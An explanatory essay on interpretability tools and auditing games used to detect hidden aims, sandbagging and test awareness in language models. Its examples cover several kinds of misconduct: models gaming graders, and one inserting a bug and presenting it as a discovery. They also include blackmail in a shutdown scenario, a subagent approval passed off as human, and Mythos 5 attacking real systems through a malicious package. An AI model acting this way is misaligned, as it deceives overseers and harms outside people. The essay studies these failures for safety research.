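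The best defence is to test a description by other means. When an early version of one Claude model answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Researchers can also edit a description and check whether the model's output changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse (and the carrots to cheese), ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, and the couplet then tended to end in "mouse"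 or "house". When they instead replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description, Opus 4.6 kept its original rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure in Opus 4.6 may therefore come from reading the wrong layer, though imperfect reconstruction could also explain it.

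An NLA is also slow. It writes around 500 tokens for every activation, so using it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens, and someone has to choose which tokens to examine. In one experiment, the researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and detected less awareness of being tested than the model had openly written down. The results also depend on the layer. For the model that exploited its grading system, an NLA near the middle layer produced descriptions of the hidden aim, while others two-thirds of the way through described particular habits but not the aim. Anthropic has released the code and some trained NLAs for open models, so outsiders can test the method but not the readings from Claude.

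### The Jacobian lens

Two months later Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs much less compute. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later, and lists them in ranked order.

Imagine changing one number in an activation very slightly. The numbers in the model's last layer shift in response, both at the current token and at later ones. Recording how much each of them shifts, for every number one could change, gives a table that mathematicians call a Jacobian. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendencies with whatever is going on in that prompt, so the researchers average it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

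J = average of ∂(last-layer activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

This leaves one fixed table, *J*, for each layer. Multiplying an activation by *J* roughly predicts the last-layer numbers it tends to lead to, and the model's own final step converts those numbers into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" shows up in the readings from the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

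Each word in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction among the activations. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the model's activations accounts for at most a tenth of their variation. The researchers compare J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small shared channel that many separate processes can read from.

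Finding "spider" in the list shows only a correlation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that the reading could be like a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. To test whether the spider representation affected the model's answer, the researchers changed it. They measured how strongly the activation pointed along the spider direction and the ant direction, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else alone. Amounts of 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

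The spider direction might have had some of "8" mixed into it, in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. The researchers tested this by also swapping the answers themselves and comparing the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model was using the animal before it had arrived at the number.

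The France experiment also addresses this objection. The researchers used the same edit to replace France with China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. An edit that only inserted "Beijing" could not have produced "Asia". This is about as strong as a causal check gets, because one edit changed three different answers as predicted.

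Those are standout examples, and the average success rates are lower. On 50 prompts like the spider one, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in the smallest Claude model tested and 70% in two larger ones. On prompts like the France one, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. It failed mostly where the original concept had barely shown up in the lens. It worked best with country names and worst with number words.

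A reading can also be accurate but have no bearing on what the model does. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The list of words in the lens was not enough to tell which tasks depended on "Spanish".

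The lens also misses things. When a model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, so it must have been keeping track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. Concepts without a one-token name appear in pieces or not at all. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. While one model was falsifying a score file, "realistic" appeared in the list, and Anthropic takes this as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the fake data look plausible. That may well be right, but a person had to infer how the word related to the data.

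The researchers also split their representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and the part outside it, which held the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside. This should worry users of NLAs, because an NLA with a score of 0.7 recovers most of the variation in an activation, but the part it loses could be the part the model acts on. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a high reconstruction score doesn't rule it out.

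### Reading the neurons themselves

All these tools put something between the researcher and the model, whether a classifier, a dictionary, a second language model or an averaged table. Goodfire's researchers think much of this is unnecessary. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". In October 2026 he estimated, from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

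Part of Cammarata's argument is that some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to have a single meaning when examined more closely. For years, the standard example of a mixed neuron was one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now says it detects V shapes. He argues that other neurons start with one meaning and gain related ones, like a neuron that first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself".

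In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model seems to rely mostly on a few strongly active neurons. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy test, since a neuron for the Titanic would pass it with the description "boats". In a harder test, the researchers removed neurons and used the descriptions to simulate them, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

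The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says in a note to the essay. The Titanic neuron, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or three is a matter of taste. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda finds the definition too loose and doesn't think the work changes the big picture much. The 90% figure and the 1.7% figure from 2023 come from different models, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who is impressed by the work overall, warns against treating the rise as a like-for-like improvement.

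A larger model may have neater neurons and still be harder to follow, because more neurons take part in each step. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the switching-off test on 23 open models and measures how many neurons each one needs to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grows about twentyfold.

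Other researchers have found support for part of Goodfire's case. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output, whereas most earlier work had looked at what makes it fire. For example, one neuron fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually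 less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Individual neurons are probably more readable than researchers believed, but what they do together remains mostly unknown. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in positive results. But anyone with enough computing power can check the claim, because Qwen's weights are public.

### How the tools compare

| Tool | Does it need a hypothesis in advance? | Does it test causes? | Can a non-specialist read the output? |
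|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, someone must label examples of the property | No, unless researchers also edit the activation along the probe's direction | The score is easy to read, but its error rate takes expertise to judge |
| Sparse autoencoder | No, but someone must name the features afterwards | Only if researchers switch a feature on or off | Partly, and the names can mislead |
| Natural language autoencoder | No | Only if researchers edit the description and feed the change back | Yes, though false details read just like true ones |
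| Jacobian lens | No | Partly: it measures average effects, and a swap tests the case at hand | The words are easy, but what they add up to is a judgement |
| Neuron descriptions | No | Only if researchers remove the neuron or trace what it adds | One at a time, yes |

The NLA's output is the easiest for the public to read, but it is also among the hardest to check, because readers can't tell from a fluent paragraph which parts the activation supports. A probe's number is less appealing, but anyone with new labelled examples can measure how often the probe is wrong. Causal tests require changing the activations of the running model, so a regulator who receives only the company's list of words or finished description cannot carry one out.

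## How often do the tools find a hidden problem?

To measure how often a tool finds hidden problems, researchers need models whose problems they already know, so they usually build such models themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Researchers can calculate a success rate from these games, but audits of real models mostly yield individual examples of problems, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems to check the results against.

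### Games with a known answer

Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, and Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on planted documents about an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models (the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training) share 52 known biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

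Four teams looked for a model's hidden aim. The three that had the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. This is weak evidence that access to the weights made the difference, because only one team lacked it and the successful teams also had the training data, which may have mattered more. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping investigators trace the odd behaviour back to the planted documents. None of the teams was in the position of an outside inspector who gets the weights but not the data.

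In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test so that people underestimate it. A red team prepared several models, only some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to work out which. The design is more useful than Anthropic's in one respect, because the blue team could also be wrong by flagging a model that was not sandbagging.

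The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Retraining a model on a correct example brought out hidden ability, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Probes and sparse autoencoders succeeded only after the blue team had learned which models were sandbagging. Those successes are weaker evidence, because anyone who knows the answer can try several probes and keep the one that agrees with it.

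### The 2026 benchmark for natural language autoencoders

Anthropic went back to its 2025 model to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the paired models that describe activations in sentences. This time the investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. The agent could talk to the target and had different tools in different runs. To win, it had to do more than list the target's odd habits. It had to show that the target knew those habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

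Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA made success at least four times as likely, but agents using it still failed in about six out of seven runs.

Runs are fairly cheap, so an investigator could do ten. If each had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. The actual chance would probably be lower, because runs that use the same NLA tend to miss the same things. The investigator would also have ten conflicting reports and no known answer to check them against.

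The test gave the NLA some advantages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at the layer where earlier work on the same planted aim had already found a relevant feature. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick, and NLAs trained at a later layer missed the aim. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, because the old rules had favoured evidence from training data. The change seems fair, and they checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand, but it makes the new figures hard to compare with older ones.

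A more serious gap is that the benchmark has only one target model, which is misaligned. The agents were told to find the root cause of that misalignment, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent with an NLA would report a hidden aim in a model that has none. Because NLAs often invent details, a regulator would want to know that rate before acting on a report.

Access to data could also make the tool unnecessary. When agents could search the text that contained the planted documents, they often found the fake study almost at once, and the NLA gave no benefit. Agents that could also search the data from later stages of training did worse, because they assumed the fault lay there and spent their time looking in the wrong place. The NLA did help these agents, mainly by connecting a habit they had already noticed with its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd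 habits they found. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

### Planted flaws under the Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers tried the Jacobian lens on a model with the same planted aim. The lens lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when someone asked the model an ordinary question such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model trained without the aim.

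They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had then begun to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. On 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function to check credit card numbers, the lens's readings of this model were full of words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while those of a clean version showed almost none. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I", and weaker when they averaged over the first words the model generated on its own. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no signal.

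These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew about both flaws when they chose which words to count, and they had a clean version of each model for comparison. In the examples they published, "reward" and "bias" appear in a list with "ai", "chat" and "assistant", where an auditor who didn't know the answer could easily overlook them. The results also depend on the choice of prompts, since an auditor who tested the cheating model only on general conversation would have found nothing.

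### What Opus 4.6 recognised but didn't say

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it had no known answers to check its findings against. One question was how often the model recognised that it was being tested without saying so. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of testing if an AI grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions.

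They applied the method to 16 evaluations, seven of the model's alignment and nine of its abilities. In 10 of the 16, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness of being tested. In seven of those 10, the model never said that it was in a test. One of the seven tests whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and Anthropic reports that 16% of its transcripts showed awareness.

The count of ten out of sixteen is uncertain. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%, which the researchers treat as the approximate noise level. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true noise level could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Small errors also add up, because one description is enough to flag a transcript. If the method wrongly flagged one description in a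 thousand at random, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts that had 50 descriptions and nothing to find. The evaluations with much higher figures are better evidence.

The best evidence that the NLA measures something real is that its readings change in the expected direction. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like requests from real users. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The readings stayed the same or fell in all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise. The readings also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards recognition of a test, and fell when they pushed the other way. So the NLA can probably show which of two evaluations the model more strongly recognizes as a test. The researchers don't claim that a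 reading of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

Besides test recognition, the same audit found misconduct. In one internal coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The Jacobian lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. In another case, the model had a subordinate AI agent approve the model's own action, then treated the approval as if it had come from a human. The lens listed "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message. A careful reader of the transcript could have caught the misconduct in both cases, but the readings are evidence of intent, which helps distinguish deliberate fabrication from confusion.

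An NLA had the same role in the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anyone reading the script could see the false line. According to the NLA, the model was thinking about how its work would be graded and meant the line to mislead the grader. None of that reasoning appeared in the model's output.

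But it is easy to read too much into evidence of intent. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the answer itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not been planning to deceive anyone. The Jacobian lens study describes what looks like the same scenario, and there the lens listed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. The researchers attribute this to the model's instructions, which had described tool results as private. A word that suggests deception may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt.

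### What Sonnet 4.5 did without its suspicions

The finding that matters most for test results came from editing a model's activations. In the blackmail scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Anthropic says earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't in any of 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the prompt. But it said in 71% of the runs that the scenario was a test, and the Jacobian lens had already listed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails.

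The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%. Luck is a poor explanation for the increase from zero. If the unedited model had also had a 7% chance of attempting blackmail in each run, the probability of no attempts in 180 independent runs would be less than one in 100,000.

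A model can score zero on a test like this for at least two reasons. It may decline because blackmail is wrong, or because it has worked out that the situation is staged. Both reasons seem to apply to Sonnet 4.5. With its suspicion suppressed, it still declined in 167 of 180 runs, often reasoning that blackmail would be wrong whatever happened to it. In a few runs, however, its suspicion seems to have prevented blackmail, which could not be seen from the original score.

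The 7% shows that a perfect score should count for less when the model probably knew it was being tested, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail a real person. Here the model's suspicion was visible in its written reasoning, which mentioned the test in most runs. Inspecting the internals let the researchers find out whether that suspicion affected its behavior. If a model doesn't write down its suspicions, they would also need the internals to detect them. In one run of the same scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail without mentioning a test, while the NLA described it as thinking "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

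### Explaining incidents

Anthropic uses model internals to explain problems that have already happened, as well as to look for them in advance through audits. One such problem was Mythos 5's attack on a real software developer during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) published its own investigation on the same day.

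The logs showed what the model did, but finding out why required experiments, and the most informative ones tested behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run from a point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. So the attack was not a chance event, and the situation alone did not cause it.

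The institute edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, making it clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall. The model also mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse. Honest confusion should produce both kinds of error, so this is good evidence of motivated reasoning, and it comes entirely from text.

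Reading the model's internals seems to have supported this account more than it revealed anything new. Anthropic's general finding that Mythos 5 knows when its actions are transgressive fits the institute's results, but the institute had already learned something similar by questioning the model.

In a September 2026 assessment of other incidents, Anthropic was more explicit about how much weight it gives to internals. In those incidents, Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises that were supposed to be offline. In the worst case, Anthropic reports, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

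In July, Anthropic more or less accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

Most of the evidence for the change again came from text. When the researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, it judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. At one decision point, the researchers added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its planned route only when the tool's output included an explicit statement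 that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

To inspect the model's internals, the researchers used NLAs and a newer tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. The readings "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might sometimes be inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state. This bears on whether Mythos 5 knew it was being dishonest but doesn't settle it. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

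They also say they most trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is slightly awkward, since relying on written reasoning had misled the company in July, and the same assessment found that the model's reasoning would have persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors that nothing real was at stake. But the tools' makers have good reasons to be careful with them, because the NLA can invent things and the template lens scores only single words. Anthropic treats a reading as meaningful evidence when the two tools point to similar concepts.

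The interpretability tools did not find the incidents either. Anthropic found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and came across the fourth while gathering more transcripts for METR, which is to investigate independently. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. An NLA is far too slow to search transcripts on this scale.

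More worryingly, Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, even though it had used NLAs in such audits since at least Opus 4.6. It attributes the miss to never having run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Tools that read activations can reveal problems only in situations that someone has thought to stage.

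### Planted and natural flaws

Mythos 5's recklessness is a natural flaw, meaning nobody put it there on purpose, and it is not much like the flaws in the games. The Haiku variant had trained on documents that spelled out its secret in plain English, so an NLA, which puts activations into words, was well suited to finding it. Some of the NLA's descriptions even named the fake Oxford study. Similarly, the cheating model's lens readings already contained words such as "fake" and "secretly" when the model had only trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. The lens may partly have been picking up what the model had read.

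Flaws that arise naturally in a model may not match any concept that the tools can put into words. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The model's readiness to explain away evidence grew over a run of more than 1,800 actions, and it may never have represented anything like "I am deceiving them". The Jacobian lens study warns that well-practised misbehaviour could become automatic and bypass the representations that the lens can read, as Claude's fluent Spanish did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, may be in a form that a model can't put into words.

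This suggests that success rates from the games are too high for natural flaws, but they could also be too low. The Haiku variant was trained to conceal its aim, whereas Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to hide evidence of its actions. A flaw that a model hasn't been trained to hide might be easier to catch, provided auditors stage the right situation. The cheating model is a useful middle case because nobody specified its wider misbehaviour, which grew out of training on real coding environments.

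A fairer test is now possible because incidents have revealed models with natural flaws that people understand fairly well. In Anthropic's re-creation of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An organiser could give such models to investigators who don't know about the incidents, such as AI agents trained before they happened, and ask which model is the most dangerous and why. If some investigators had access to the models' internals and others only to their text, the results would show how much inspecting the internals helps with the kind of flaw that has actually caused harm.

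## Can inspection show that a danger is absent?

A single example can show that a model has a hidden problem. The false line that Mythos Preview put into its own script showed that the model sometimes misleads its graders. Showing that it never does so would require evidence about every script it might write.

A warning from a tool can also lead to further checks. If the tool lists "fraud" among a model's likely words, researchers can suppress the pattern behind that word and see whether the model's behaviour changes, or search the training data for the pattern's source. If the tool finds nothing, they have nothing to suppress or trace. The fault may be absent, the tool may have missed it, or the relevant pattern may have been inactive at the time. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares a deceptive model that has never had a chance to seize power with a factory cleaning robot that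 has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The lack of a plan doesn't show what the robot would do there.

### Nanda's case against high reliability

In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability would probably not lead to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. He had once believed it would. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

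One of his reasons is that the readings contain errors, because the tools miss part of what they describe and researchers can misinterpret the rest. Another is that nobody has an independent record of what a large model is computing, so researchers judge their tools by indirect measures such as reconstruction scores and can't tell how accurate the readings are.

Finally, researchers may have missed something. Besides its tidy mechanisms, a model seems to have many minor, odd rules of thumb and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception would be one of the tidy mechanisms, but he isn't sure. He asks whether ruling it out would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

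Developers could avoid the question by building a second model from only the parts that people understand and using it instead. Any deception in the parts left out would be gone. This would work in principle, but current explanations are far too incomplete to build a capable model from, and a part that seems understood may do more than its label describes.

Another proposal is to look for lies rather than plans. If a model represents facts in a simple way, a detector could flag every case in which its output contradicts what it represents as true. Strategic deception usually involves some lying, so a detector that caught every lie would catch most strategic deception without anyone having to find the plan. But the detector would have to be nearly perfect, even in untested situations. It could also miss a false statement that the model's own reasoning has led it to represent as true, as may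 have happened with Mythos 5 and the live internet.

Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, but he objects to people holding them to a standard that interpretability would also fail. He also admits that he is forecasting research that hasn't happened yet, and that large numbers of AI researchers might do some of it.

He concludes that inspection should be one layer of defence among several, as in his Swiss cheese model. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to show this "tells us little".

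### Would other methods do the job better?

A stronger objection is that the inspection layer may not be worth having. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ségerie (2023) argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He writes that if DeepMind announced the discovery of deception in a language model, its researchers would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting. Interpretability has mostly explained things that researchers had already noticed. For example, they saw "grokking", in which a model suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples, before they looked inside the model to find out why it happens.

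Ségerie is particularly doubtful about proving that a danger is absent by listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Like Nanda, he thinks harmless-looking parts can add up to something dangerous. A feature can also look dangerous when it isn't. For example, a feature that responds to pictures of guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun.

Much of what has happened since 2023 supports him. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute learned most of what they know about Mythos 5's attacks by replaying transcripts with details changed. Developers can also argue that a danger is absent without looking inside a model, by showing that the model isn't capable of it. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests two abilities that a model would need for scheming (knowingly and deceptively pursuing an aim its developer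 doesn't share): working out what setting it is running in, and reasoning about how to get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, whatever its aims are. The researchers made this argument for the Gemini models of the time.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but it holds only while models fail the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's October 2026 safety report, which "cannot rule out" that the new model, without extra safeguards, is approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model could also fail the tests on purpose, and the institute's investigators could not reliably detect this in their sandbagging game.

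Sceptics of interpretability often prefer to read a model's written reasoning, and in March 2026 they had good evidence for this approach. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told models how to write their reasoning, for example by not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Most of the other models tested stayed below 10%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1%. If a model can't avoid a word when asked to, it probably can't disguise a plan over several pages.

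But even text that is hard to control can leave things out. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

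Full access to the reasoning can even make a monitor worse. Exame reports a test by the AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of simulated security work by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full written reasoning. OpenAI, which published the result, doesn't say how many records there were or why the reviewer did worse. Perhaps the reasoning contained plausible excuses, as Mythos 5's did. The institute also warns that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. In other published tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they had missed from the actions alone, so this result doesn't mean that monitors should ignore it.

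AI models may write out less of their reasoning in future, partly because of cost. The Russian business magazine Инк notes OpenAI's finding that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company handling millions of requests has a reason to choose the stronger one. OpenAI's researchers conclude that checks on written reasoning need to be combined with analysis of a model's actions, results and internal processes.

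Ségerie's claim therefore seems about right for faults that show in behaviour, where prompting takes little effort and is easy to repeat. It is weaker when a model behaves well and nobody knows why. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on the blackmail test became less reassuring after researchers edited its activations. The rival methods can't prove that a danger is absent either, so it makes sense to ask how much each one should change anyone's mind.

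### What a clean report is worth

As an illustration, suppose that inspectors test 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden aim. Assume their tool detects 12% of hidden aims, which is the low end of what Anthropic's AI agents achieved with a natural language autoencoder on one planted aim. Assume it also raises a false alarm on 1% of models that have no hidden aim. The 1% is a guess, because Anthropic's benchmark included no such models.

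The tool flags 12 of the 100 models with a hidden aim and 9 of the 900 without one, so about 57% of the 21 flagged models have a hidden aim. Of the 979 models that get a clean report, 88, or about 9%, have a hidden aim. A clean report therefore lowers the estimated probability of a hidden aim only slightly, from 10% to about 9%. The table compares this tool with one that detects 90% of hidden aims.

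| Detection rate | Result | Models with a hidden aim | Sound models | Chance of a hidden aim after this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Alarm | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| 12% | Clean | 88 | 891 | 9% |
| 90% | Alarm | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 90% | Clean | 10 | 891 | 1.1% |

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

odds after an alarm = odds before × d / f

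odds after a clean report = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The odds of a problem before inspection are 1 to 9. An alarm from the weaker tool multiplies them by 0.12 / 0.01, or 12. A clean report multiplies them by 0.88 / 0.99, or about 0.89, which barely changes them. An alarm can therefore be strong evidence even if the tool misses most problems, as long as false alarms are rare, but a clean report is strong evidence only if the tool misses very few. Reducing false alarms hardly strengthens a clean report. Even with no false alarms, a clean report from the weaker tool would only lower the chance of a problem from 10% to about 9%.

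The alarm result depends on that guess of 1%. If the tool instead flagged 10% of sound models, there would be 90 false alarms for every 12 real ones, and an alarm would raise the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 12%. A regulator shouldn't assume that alarms are trustworthy just because the formula shows that they can be.

The formula also shows how far the tools are from what Nanda means by reliable. To reduce a 10% chance of a hidden aim to 0.1% with one clean report, a tool with a 1% false alarm rate would have to detect about 99.1% of hidden aims. It would have to detect that share of aims that arise naturally in new models, but the figures so far come from games with deliberately planted aims.

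### Why repeating the test adds less than it seems to

Running the weak tool many times could give stronger evidence. If the runs were independent, ten clean runs in a row would multiply the odds of a hidden aim by 0.89 ten times, lowering its probability to about 3.3%.

But runs of the same tool are unlikely to be independent. Suppose instead that the tool always finds the 12% of hidden aims that it can put into words and never finds the rest. Its average detection rate is still 12%, but every later run repeats the result of the first. After ten clean runs, the chance of a hidden aim is therefore still 9%, the same as after one.

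The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the tool can't detect half of all hidden aims and finds the others 24% of the time, ten clean runs leave the chance of a hidden aim at about 6%. Each additional clean run lowers that chance by less, because the flawed models that still pass are increasingly those whose aims the tool can't detect. Anthropic's 12% comes from repeated runs on a single model, so it shows that results vary by luck between runs, but not how detection would vary between models.

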